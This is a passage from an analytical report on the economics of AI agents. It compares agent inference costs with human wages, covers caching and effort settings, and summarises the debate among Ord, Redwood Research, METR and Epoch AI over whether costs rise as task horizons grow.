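Caching can change the result more than most differences between models. A comparison that ignored caching would put the cost of the first section's hundred-step run at $10.50, more than six times the correct figure of $1.60.

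Many models also have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Sun and colleagues tested eight models at different settings on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved even at its lowest setting and at every setting above it, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for these SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at very high effort. The number of model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, so the model reread its record more often. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, made about four times as many calls as it did at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

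A single cost ratio for "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore means little without the effort setting. High effort may still be worth paying for on harder tasks, since it often raises the overall success rate. But each model on TerminalBench failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting and found that such reversals are about as common as chance would produce.

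Running an agent at low effort first, and retrying at the highest effort only if it failed, usually cost less than always using the highest effort. On TerminalBench, this policy raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and reduced its cost by 17.4%. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. The policy also needs a reliable way to detect failures. Sun and colleagues don't include the cost of human checking, which would reduce the savings if a person had to check each result.

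### The cost of waiting

Sun and colleagues add the user's waiting time to the price of the tokens:

total cost = price of tokens + wage × (tokens generated / generation speed)

At 100 tokens a second, the hundred-step run in the earlier example would generate its 40,000 tokens in just under seven minutes. Paying a person $33.54 an hour to wait for it would cost $3.73, more than twice the $1.60 for the tokens. At METR's wage, the wait would cost about $16.

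For GPT-5.6 Terra on TerminalBench, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting in the comparison. Starting with low effort could save a user 4.8% when only tokens are counted but 19.5% when waiting is included, because the model generated less text overall.

These costs are calculated from a formula, not measured from what users lost. The formula leaves out the time an agent spends running commands, which can be long if it is running simulations or training a model. It also charges the full wage for every second of waiting, which assumes the user can do nothing else. That may be nearly true for a programmer waiting two minutes for a small correction. But someone who leaves ten agents running overnight loses very little, and charging for each agent's running time separately would count the same person's time ten times.

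A cost comparison should count waiting and checking separately, because a company can avoid most waiting costs by giving its staff other work, but it can't avoid checking costs unless a program can do the checking. A user who switches between several agents may also need longer to check each result, because they have to remember what the task was.

### What AISI and OpenAI spend

AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular, which allowed 1,000 turns, spent less than $1 on average for easy tasks and up to $20 for most hard ones. A few of its hardest tasks cost nearly $100 a run.

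At METR's wage, $10 pays for about four minutes of human work and $60 for 25. If an agent succeeded only once in ten attempts at $10 each, the cost per success would equal 42 minutes' pay. On cyber tasks that take people several hours, agents can therefore fail most of the time and still cost less than a person. AISI says that large evaluations become expensive mainly because they need many tasks and several runs of each. At its average of $10 per attempt, running a hundred tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000.

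OpenAI's spending on agents for its own researchers is much higher, though the figures cover a day's use rather than a single task. The amounts below are at list prices. The September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the others come from OpenAI.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
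|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The October median is about twice the $1,149 that a person would earn in an eight-hour day at METR's assumed wage. This doesn't show that agents cost twice as much as the people they replace, because a researcher may have several agents working at once, and together they may do much more than one person's work. OpenAI also doesn't pay list prices for its own models, although running them takes up processors that it could otherwise use for customers or for training.

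OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of ten would accept being cut to six, each remaining person's agents are worth about two thirds of a researcher. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list price, so they would be worth that price only if a researcher cost OpenAI at least $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 over 250 working days. This estimate is very rough because it combines a median survey answer with median spending. The average researcher probably spends far more than the median, which would raise the break-even figure further.

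## Have agents become dearer relative to humans as horizons grew?

On METR's tasks, agents have probably not become more expensive relative to humans as their time horizons grew. But on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, the model can cost as much as a human or more. Toby Ord saw those high costs as a sign that frontier agents are becoming less affordable. Redwood Research disagreed, first in an essay with invented data and later in a study of METR's runs.

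### How Ord read hourly costs from METR's chart

METR's chart of horizons by release date doesn't show what the work cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that forecasts of when agents will do a week's or a year's work need this information. He estimates that over seven years models grew 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If the computing for each token grows in proportion to the model's size, each task took 400 million times as much computing. Horizons grew only several thousandfold, from a few seconds to a few hours. Cheaper hardware and more efficient models therefore had to cut costs by a factor of roughly 100,000 just to keep agents' cost for an hour's worth of human work from rising.

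Ord measures an agent's "hourly" cost. This is the cost of running the agent on a task as long as its 50% horizon, divided by the number of hours the task takes a human. Dividing the hourly cost by the human hourly wage gives the cost ratio.

He first asked METR for its spending on each model, but METR explained that the totals wouldn't answer his question. Because of its plateau rule, METR may spend just enough on one model and many times more than necessary on another.

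Ord turned instead to a chart in METR's report on GPT-5, which shows how each model's horizon rises with spending on tokens. Both axes are logarithmic, and doubling both the spending and the horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged, so each hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. Lower costs lie further to the left. Human engineers roughly follow such a line, at $120 an hour at best.

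Each agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens. For each one, Ord drew the cheapest line that touches the curve and named the point of contact the sweet spot. If x is the spending and h(x) is the horizon it buys, the hourly cost x/h(x) is lowest where

d ln h / d ln x = 1

The left-hand side is the elasticity, the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more spending. The sweet spot is where the average horizon per dollar is highest. By then each additional dollar already adds less horizon than the one before, so diminishing returns set in before this point, not exactly at it as Ord writes.

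Ord marks the start of the plateau at the point where the elasticity has fallen to 0.1, so that 10% more spending adds only 1% to the horizon. He calls this the saturation point and admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

The table below compares his figures with the human's $120 an hour. The last column doubles the agent's share, because an agent needs two attempts per success on average on tasks at its 50% horizon.

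| Model | Point on its curve | Hourly cost | Share of human cost, per attempt | Share of human cost, per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4 | Start of plateau | $13 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% | 200% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% | 67% |
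| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 292% | 583% |

At $350 an hour, OpenAI's o3 costs $525 for one attempt at a 1.5-hour task and about $1,050 per success. A human would do the same task for $180.

Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the start of the plateau. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects an unsustainable rise in spending, and practical uses of agents will lag further and further behind it. Two months later, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he called the result only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

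Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of the older o1, and Ord wouldn't be surprised if the true costs were several times lower. If they were a third of the estimates, an attempt by o3 would cost $175, about the same as the human, and a success would cost $350.

He also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, so he shows only a link between cost and horizon, and some of his figures don't fit a rise over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 have the same sweet-spot cost, although they were released about a year apart. GPT-5 came out four months after o3, yet it handles longer tasks at about a third of the hourly cost. That comparison is shaky because both prices may be estimates, but it suggests that costs fell.

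### Longer tasks or a larger share of the human cost?

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that agents' spending can rise because they complete tasks that would also take a human longer, or because they spend a larger fraction of the human cost on the same task.

Suppose an agent spends $5 on a one-hour task for which a human would charge $120. If its successor spends $40 on an eight-hour task for which the human would charge $960, spending has risen eightfold, but both agents cost about 4% as much as the human. If the successor instead spends $400, it costs about 42% as much. Another tenfold increase in that ratio would make the agent cost about four times as much as the human. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with whether a gain in horizon can be repeated without bringing agents closer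 to human cost.

He illustrates this with curves of horizon against budget for successive generations of models. Each curve is a Pareto frontier, showing the longest horizon that each budget can buy. He says clearly that the data are invented. The human frontier is a straight line by definition, because a task twice as long costs twice as much. The agents' frontiers start out parallel to it at a much lower cost, then flatten. A better model's frontier is a little further to the left, because the model is more efficient, and stays straight up to longer tasks.

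Greenblatt then redraws the curves with the cost ratio on the horizontal axis. The straight part becomes vertical, because longer tasks there cost the same fraction of human pay. A model that reaches higher up it can complete longer tasks at the same cost ratio. He uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains from moving to the right, towards human cost.

Gains of that kind run out. Greenblatt suggests that beyond the straight part of the curve, in areas where work is easy to check, doubling the horizon might take about eight times as much inference compute. The horizon would then grow as compute to the power of 1/3. Ord's two figures for GPT-5 give almost the same exponent. Spending rises from about $10 to $240 while the horizon rises from 45 minutes to 2 hours, so the exponent is ln 2.67 / ln 24.6, or 0.31.

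With an exponent of 1/3, each doubling of the horizon quadruples the ratio of agent cost to human cost. An agent that starts at 1/32 of human cost would reach parity after two and a half doublings, with a horizon 5.7 times as long. With the exponent of 0.65 from AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling would raise the ratio by only about 45%, so the horizon could grow much further before the agent reached parity.

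Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from agents completing longer tasks at a similar cost relative to humans. He allowed for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much higher spending relative to human cost. He had no measurements to support this, so he showed only how Ord's conclusion could be wrong.

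### What can a run that is cut off early show?

Ord replied in the comments that the early part of METR's curves is even steeper than Greenblatt had assumed. He estimated by eye that some have an elasticity of 5 or more, so doubling the spending makes the horizon at least 32 times as long. He thought this strengthened the case for treating the early part separately. But he noted that sweet spots and saturation points can become more expensive, even per hour, when a new model is better than the old one at every budget. He agreed that there may be a harmless and a problematic kind of inference scaling, but doubted that Greenblatt had found the right way to distinguish them.

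Newer models aren't better at every budget. On a similar METR chart with budgets in tokens instead of dollars, o1 has a longer horizon than o3 or GPT-5 when the budget is small.

Greenblatt answered that METR's curves are not Pareto frontiers, and Ord accepted the point. METR gave each agent one large budget and then calculated how it would have scored if stopped earlier. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explains that the token chart counts every unfinished run as a failure.

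METR (2026) notes in a review of capability metrics that results from within one run can be compared with results from separate runs only if the agent's actions don't depend on what it expects to happen later. METR's agents probably don't meet this condition. METR's David Rein says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that the scaffold tells recent models their token limit, which has been around 8 million.

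Suppose an agent could finish a 30-minute task for $1 but is told it can spend $20, so it keeps testing its work until it has spent $6. The curve would show an hourly cost of $12, although the agent could have done the work for $2 an hour. If many runs finish at about the same spending, the horizon also jumps at that point, which might explain slopes as steep as 5. Newer models may tend to use more of a large budget. If so, hourly costs on the chart could rise even if the minimum cost of doing the work had not.

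If METR built the dollar chart the same way as the token chart, the spending on its horizontal axis is also a limit. The $525 for o3 would then be the most that an attempt could cost, and the average would be lower because runs that finish early cost less.

Ord's method could also err in the opposite direction, by placing the start of some models' plateaus too early and making it look too cheap. METR's scaffold reminds the model to submit when it has almost run out of tokens, and some models' horizons jump just after the reminder, so they must have been making progress while the curve looked flat. Ord mentions this problem and hopes that METR will fix it in later charts.

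### Redwood's study of METR's runs

Redwood Research later studied the ratio of agent cost to human cost in METR's runs. On tasks at each model's horizon, the ratio had not risen as horizons grew. Among the tasks that agents solved, the ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Horizons still doubled about every three months when spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

The ratio at a model's horizon is Ord's hourly cost divided by the human wage, so the study directly addresses his question. It finds that agents have not become more expensive relative to humans as horizons grew. The result for solved tasks matches the straight part of Greenblatt's curves, where a task ten times as long costs about ten times as much. It also fits AISI's finding that the minimum number of tokens needed for a task grows no faster than the task's length.

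The capped trend is the strongest of these results. At Ord's human wage, the cap of 1/32 of human pay comes to $3.75 per hour of human work, or $7.50 for a two-hour task. If METR's trend had depended on agents spending a growing share of what a human would be paid, this cap should have slowed it. Rein puts the uncapped doubling time since 2024 at about four months, so the capped trend shows no sign of being slower.

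This cap rises with the length of the task, so a model with a horizon ten times as long may spend ten times as much at its horizon. Falling token prices also let later models use more tokens for the same share of human pay. The capped trend therefore combines the effects of better models and cheaper tokens, and separating them would take experiments at matched budgets.

The cap might even make progress look faster than it was. A one-minute task costs $2 in human pay, so the cap limits the agent to about 6 cents. Older models, whose horizons were short, may have needed more than that to do their best. If the cap shortened their horizons more than those of newer models, it would make the trend steeper. This could partly explain why the capped doubling time is three months rather than four, though differences in the models and dates each trend covers could also explain it.

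METR's token limits could also make long tasks look cheaper in the study than they would be if agents could spend more on them. Suppose that 8 million tokens cost $10 with caching, which is 17% of a human's pay for a 30-minute task but only 1% for an 8-hour task. If an agent needed $100 to complete the 8-hour task, or about 10% of human pay, it would run out of tokens and the task would not appear among the solved ones.

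METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that few tasks were affected in this way. The model had 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget at that point, but it improved only modestly beyond 5 million. In any case, the agents reached their published horizons within METR's limits. The limits make the study a weaker guide to the cost of longer tasks in future but don't undermine its explanation of past growth.

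### The average dollar and the last dollar

Returns on the last part of the budget can be very poor even when the average cost is low. Ord's figures put GPT-5's horizon at 45 minutes with about $10 and 2 hours with $240. If the slope β is 0.6 at both budgets, the model solves about 30% of two-hour tasks with $10 and 50% with $240.

If every run used its whole budget, each success would cost about $33 with the small budget and $480 with the large one. The large budget adds $230 per run but raises the success rate by only 20 percentage points, so each additional success costs about $1,150, while a human would do the task for $240. It therefore makes sense to give the agent $10 and pass its failures to a person, provided that someone can tell cheaply which attempts failed.

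METR's Tom Cunningham gives a general rule for how much to spend. As Cunningham (2026) shows in *Expenditure on Agents*, a buyer should stop when the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar of value. If V is the value of the work and E is the spending, then dV/dE = 1 at that point, so the elasticity is

(dV/dE) × (E/V) = E/V

If we value a horizon at the human wages for that many hours, E/V is the cost ratio, and the buyer should stop where the elasticity equals it. By Ord's definition, the elasticity of Grok 4's curve is about 0.1 at the start of its plateau, where its cost ratio is 11%. A buyer should therefore stop at about this point, even though the agent still costs only a ninth as much as a human. Another hour of horizon would cost about $130, slightly more than an hour of human work. This is only a rough guide, because a longer horizon isn't the same as more finished work.

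Cunningham also argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a human or not do it at all. This would explain how both Redwood's and Ord's figures could be right. Redwood found low cost ratios on solved tasks because expensive successes are rare. Ord found high hourly costs because he looked at models near their plateau, where extra spending achieves little.

METR's experiments on the NanoGPT speedrun fit this pattern. METR spent more than $10,000 on agent runs, but it estimates that the agents were more cost-effective than human engineers only up to budgets of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. METR argues that the choice of budget becomes important when an agent is still making progress as its token spending approaches the human's pay, and matters less when the agent stops improving well below that cost.

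### Failed runs and human times

The result for solved tasks excludes the cost of failed runs. At the 50% horizon, every model succeeds half the time by definition, so including failures roughly doubles the ratio of agent cost to human cost for all of them. The trend would change only if failed runs had become more expensive relative to successful ones.

This objection applies less to the capped trend, because the cap also limits spending on failed attempts. If each attempt can cost at most 1/32 of human pay and half of attempts fail, as they do at the 50% horizon, each success costs at most 1/16 of human pay on average. This excludes the cost of checking the work.

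Someone who needs higher reliability has to give the agent shorter tasks. In the discussion thread, Basil Halperin asked Ord what 99% reliability would cost for an agent that can do 70-minute tasks at 50% reliability for $100. Ord answered that, if the failure rate is constant, the agent could do one-minute tasks at 99% reliability for $1.43 each. An attempt costs about $86 per hour of task length in both cases. The cost per success falls from $171 to $87 per hour, but only for one-minute tasks. Ord warns that 99% horizons are very uncertain, and that two ways of estimating them differ by a factor of 20.

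The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain. METR says its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. An agent at 1/32 of METR's human cost would cost between about a sixth and just over half as much as a maintainer who works 5 to 18 times faster than an outside contractor.

If the overestimate is the same for all tasks, it makes agents look cheaper than they are without changing the trend. A larger overestimate on long tasks would be more serious, because it could hide a rise in the cost ratio. Such a bias is hard to rule out because METR relies on expert estimates for part of its suite.

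### Which models should the comparison include?

Ord's analysis covered only models that were state of the art at release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects to this and notes that later models can often do the same work for much less. A company that needs a two-hour horizon doesn't have to keep paying what the first model with that horizon cost.

Even current models that perform similarly can differ greatly in cost. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research and development tasks in June and July 2026. The scores below are the best of three attempts, and the costs are averages per task at public prices.

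| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.790 | $89.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.772 | $16.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.757 | $33.00 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 scored lower but cost only about $4 per task. An analyst who tracked only the top scorer would record a cost more than five times that of GPT-5.5, for a score just 0.018 higher. The trend in frontier costs can therefore rise or fall sharply depending on which model ranks first. Greenblatt's frontiers avoid this problem because they use the cheapest way to reach each horizon.

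Token use also depends on how a model was evaluated. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an interface that couldn't generate several options in one call, so the scaffold used more tokens for each action. This partly explains why METR's chart shows the model using more tokens than earlier ones, and METR warns against comparing the models' token counts directly.

### Is a longer task worth more than its hours of wages?

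Ord's hourly cost and Redwood's cost ratio both treat a two-hour task as worth twice as much as a one-hour task. Under that assumption, agents must eventually become uneconomic if their costs more than double each time the horizon doubles. Ben West, a co-author of METR's original paper, called the assumption an implausible simplification in the discussion thread with Ord. He pointed to charts in which OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, which could mean that the value of better models is rising as fast as their cost.

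Ord thought the charts were probably accurate but didn't accept that more compute had caused the higher revenue. Revenue depends on competition, prices and the number of new customers as well as model capability. He thought it more likely that rising revenue let OpenAI buy more compute, or that the company charged whatever it needed to match its investment. The charts also cover the whole company, so they can't show what a longer task is worth.

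Delegating longer tasks could still save supervision time on top of the wages for the work itself. If each check takes 15 minutes of a person's time at $120 an hour, checking eight one-hour tasks costs $240. Checking one eight-hour task might take longer than 15 minutes, but probably not two hours, and nobody has to write instructions for each part. An agent that can take on the whole task could be worth more than one that needs it split into eight parts, even if both have the same cost ratio.

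For a buyer who could hire a person instead, wages still limit what an agent is worth. Paying $480 for an agent to do a two-hour task makes sense only if the agent is faster or better, or if no suitable person is available. A failed attempt is also sometimes much worse than no attempt, as Ord notes, and this may be more common with long tasks, where a mistake can go unnoticed for longer.

### What has each side established?

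Ord has shown that a model's horizon is a poor guide to what work of that length costs. Grok 4's hourly cost rises about 32-fold between its sweet spot and the start of its plateau, and GPT-5's rises ninefold between 45 minutes and 2 hours. Errors in the disputed prices wouldn't affect these ratios, because they would change both of a model's hourly costs by the same factor. But the ratios may be inaccurate because they come from curves based on runs that METR cut off early. Ord's evidence that hourly costs have risen from one generation of models to the next is much weaker.

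Redwood's study gives good reason to think that METR's trend did not depend on agents costing a growing share of human pay. It can't show that this will continue for tasks that take weeks, which METR's suite and budgets were not designed to measure. Rein expects very long tasks to become expensive as models learn to use inference compute better. Ord expects METR's horizons to keep rising, partly because of higher spending, and AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027 onwards. If he is right about the spending, horizons measured with spending capped at 1/32 of human cost should start growing more slowly than the ones METR publishes.

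## How fast does work of a given length become cheaper?

On question benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 per year. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent figure for agent work of a given length, such as tasks that take a person two hours. Meanwhile, the cost of running the highest-scoring model has risen. Both trends can hold at once because the highest-scoring models reach scores that earlier models could not.

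### How costs can rise and fall together

In the invented example below, each agent's cost per attempt at first rises in proportion to task length. Near the agent's limit, the cost rises eightfold with each doubling of length, the rate Greenblatt suggested for work that is easy to check.

| Human time | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| 1 hour | $1 | $0.20 |
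| 2 hours | $8 | $0.40 |
| 4 hours | Can't do it | $0.80 |
| 8 hours | Can't do it | $6.40 |
| 16 hours | Can't do it | $51.20 |

The newer agent does one-hour tasks for a fifth of the older agent's price and two-hour tasks for a twentieth. But the longest task it can do costs $51, compared with $8 for the older agent's longest task. Someone who always gives the best agent the longest task it can do will therefore pay more than six times as much per task, even though tasks of a given length have become cheaper.

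Relative to human work, the newer agent is still slightly cheaper at its limit, at $3.20 per human hour compared with $4.

The price of completing a task falls fastest for tasks near the limit of the older agent's ability, where that agent had to spend heavily to succeed. The measured rate of decline therefore depends on how hard the chosen tasks were for the models available at the start.

### The price of a fixed benchmark score

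Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated what it cost to run each of three benchmarks on many models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest token prices on sale at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. A model with cheap tokens gains nothing by this measure if it needs many more of them. They then fitted

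ln(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b₂ × time

where s is the model's score. The coefficient b₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at an unchanged score, so the cost falls by a factor of exp(−b₂) a year. The main fit leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
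| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

A factor below 1 means that costs rose, so the SWE-bench Verified data are compatible with an increase of almost half. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the models, costs fell more slowly, by 3.8×, 7.0× and 1.6× a year. The faster rates apply to buyers who keep switching to the cheapest model.

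As in the invented example, prices fell fastest for the hardest work. The cost of reaching the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

To find out why costs fell, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Because anyone can download and run these models, competition should keep their price close to the cost of serving them. The price of reaching a given score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics benchmark. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year, which leaves roughly threefold a year from better models and software.

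The cost of running the record-holding model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record results. At the low end of both ranges, if last year's record score cost $100, the same score would cost $20 today, and this year's record would cost $300, which is 15 times as much.

Some of the rise in scores is associated with this extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year among the most economical models, but by only 0.68 a year with cost held constant. Holding cost constant slowed the rise much less on the other two benchmarks.

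### How long does a new capability stay expensive?

Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given capability falls "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. It based this on examples and a reading of the available evidence, without fitting a trend of its own. It gives no figure for how long a new capability stays expensive, but the rate implies one. If an agent first does a task at k times the human's pay and the cost falls by a factor of R a year, the two costs become equal after

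ln k / ln R years

If an AI's cost for a task starts at ten times the human's pay, it would fall to the human's pay in a year at the faster rate and in about 17 months at the slower one. Epoch AI gives the example of a project that first costs $50,000. At the faster rate, it costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

Epoch AI disagrees with Ord about whether the shift towards inference compute puts a lasting burden on users. Ord argued that it does, because a developer can spread the one-time cost of training a model over all its customers, but someone has to pay for inference on every task. Epoch AI accepts that newly possible tasks often need long and costly runs, but expects those runs to become cheap quickly as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and move to better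 hardware.

Epoch AI also questions how Ord compared inference with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by trial and reward. Ord estimated that developers need 10,000 times more of this training to match the effect of 100 times more inference compute. He based this mainly on the slopes of two lines on an OpenAI chart with unnumbered horizontal axes. Epoch AI notes that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope for training, although the experiment it cites used far less compute than OpenAI's models. If training has improved that much, developers could raise capabilities with less extra inference than Ord expects.

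In September, Roodman followed up with a larger measurement for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought* (2026). Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the measure follows the cheapest way of reaching each score.

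The price of reaching a particular score can fall at a rate far from that average. In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*. The price fell 750-fold, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

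Yeniçağ also reports that the decline slowed from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter after two years, or from about 75-fold a year to just under 5-fold. Extending the 13-fold average could therefore make future work look much cheaper than it will be. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* says that Epoch AI has data only from 2023 onwards and extrapolated the earlier part of its five-year comparison with other technologies.

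### Price per token and price per task

The cost of a task is the average price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so price per token alone doesn't show whether a task has become cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much.

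Token prices can understate the cost of using reasoning models, which can have cheap tokens but use many of them. Epoch AI's earlier study of token prices found that the price of reaching various benchmark scores fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower rates partly to counting tokens as well as prices. Their data also start later and include many more models per benchmark.

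Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to measure both prices for the market as a whole. The study combines about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models with scores on 64 benchmarks. From each tested model's scores, Zhu estimated a single capability value, θ, and then fitted

ln(price) = α + βθ + δ

where δ has a separate value for each month. Changes in δ show how the price moved at constant capability. Zhu repeated the fit over successive 13-month windows, which lets the premium for capability, β, change over time.

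Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Existing models' list prices fell by 7% a year. Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no clear fall from January to July 2026.

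Zhu treats it as established that the quality-adjusted price per token fell faster than list prices, but how fast it fell is less certain. Estimates of the annual decline range from 29% to 59%, depending on how the analysis handles errors in θ and which benchmarks it uses. Dropping six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into newer models' training data barely changes the ranking of models, but it changes the estimated distances between them, which the price index depends on.

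The price per completed task is much less certain. Zhu first concluded from seven-month windows that it had stopped falling, although over 13-month windows it fell faster than the price per token. Zhu has since withdrawn that conclusion. Depending on the window, the revised estimates are a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% or a fall of 38%, and all three intervals include no change. One reason is that Artificial Analysis, the company whose token counts Zhu used, began publishing tokens per task only in mid-2026. It measured older models retrospectively, and only those it was still evaluating.

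Zhu's decline of 40% a year is much slower than the 5- to 13-fold falls in the other studies. It describes typical prices across the market, while the other studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score. But even in Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Part of the remaining gap may be because newer models reach the same score with fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. The studies also cover different periods and benchmarks.

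### From exam questions to long agent tasks

SWE-bench Verified is the only one of these benchmarks that resembles the software tasks on METR's chart, and its 13 data points can't rule out rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues left out the newer benchmarks of long agent work. The best-supported rates therefore come from games or from questions that a model answers in one reply.

Agents also use a different mix of tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* measures this on five software repair tasks, using the model Kimi K3 at list prices.

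| Low effort setting | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows that these runs used about 27 input tokens for every output token. Zhu tests price averages that weight input at most ten times as heavily as output, and the list prices exclude caching discounts. If a provider halved its price for cached input, these runs would cost 13% less, but the index wouldn't change.

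Long tasks also require reliability that a benchmark score may not measure. Suppose a small new model costs a tenth as much per attempt as an older, larger one, but makes a fatal mistake on 2% of steps instead of 1%. On a ten-step task, the small model costs about a ninth as much per success. On a hundred-step task, it succeeds 13% of the time and the large one 37%, so the small model costs 28% as much per success. On a 300-step task, it costs about twice as much. Agents can often repair their mistakes, which weakens this effect, but a saving on short questions could still shrink or disappear on long tasks.

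Epoch AI has similar doubts about its own estimate. Small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't be a capable general agent, however good its training.

The price of long tasks could also fall faster than the price of answering questions, because when an agent needs fewer steps, its input cost falls more than proportionally. But in a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns of a coming shortage of computing that would raise the price of access to the most capable models and particularly affect agents that must reread long records.

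No published series appears to track the cost of a fixed time horizon, such as the cost of the cheapest agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks. METR's "expenditure at fixed score" would come closer if METR applied it to tasks of one length across several generations of models. The cost ratios in the previous section mostly describe each model at its own horizon, so task length changes from model to model.

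Ord's hourly costs allow one crude comparison at a fixed task length. An attempt at a 1.5-hour task costs about $95 with GPT-5, interpolating between his two points for that model, which is less than a fifth of the $525 it costs with o3. The prices behind both figures are doubtful.

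## How much of the growth comes from better models and how much from more spending?

Better models account for more than half of the past year's growth in AISI's cyber horizons, even for an evaluator who raised the token budget twentyfold over the same period. The exact share is ambiguous because newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones did, and that extra gain depends on both the new model and the higher spending.

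### Why the shares depend on the order

Suppose that evaluators test an old model, m₁, with a small budget, B₁, and later test a new model, m₂, with a large budget, B₂. Counted in doublings, the growth in the horizon is the gain from switching models at the small budget plus the gain from then raising the new model's budget:

log₂ [h(m₂, B₂) / h(m₁, B₁)] = log₂ [h(m₂, B₁) / h(m₁, B₁)] + log₂ [h(m₂, B₂) / h(m₂, B₁)]

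It is just as valid to raise the old model's budget first and switch models afterwards:

log₂ [h(m₂, B₂) / h(m₁, B₁)] = log₂ [h(m₁, B₂) / h(m₁, B₁)] + log₂ [h(m₂, B₂) / h(m₁, B₂)]

Both equations give the same total, but they can divide it differently. Take these invented horizons:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
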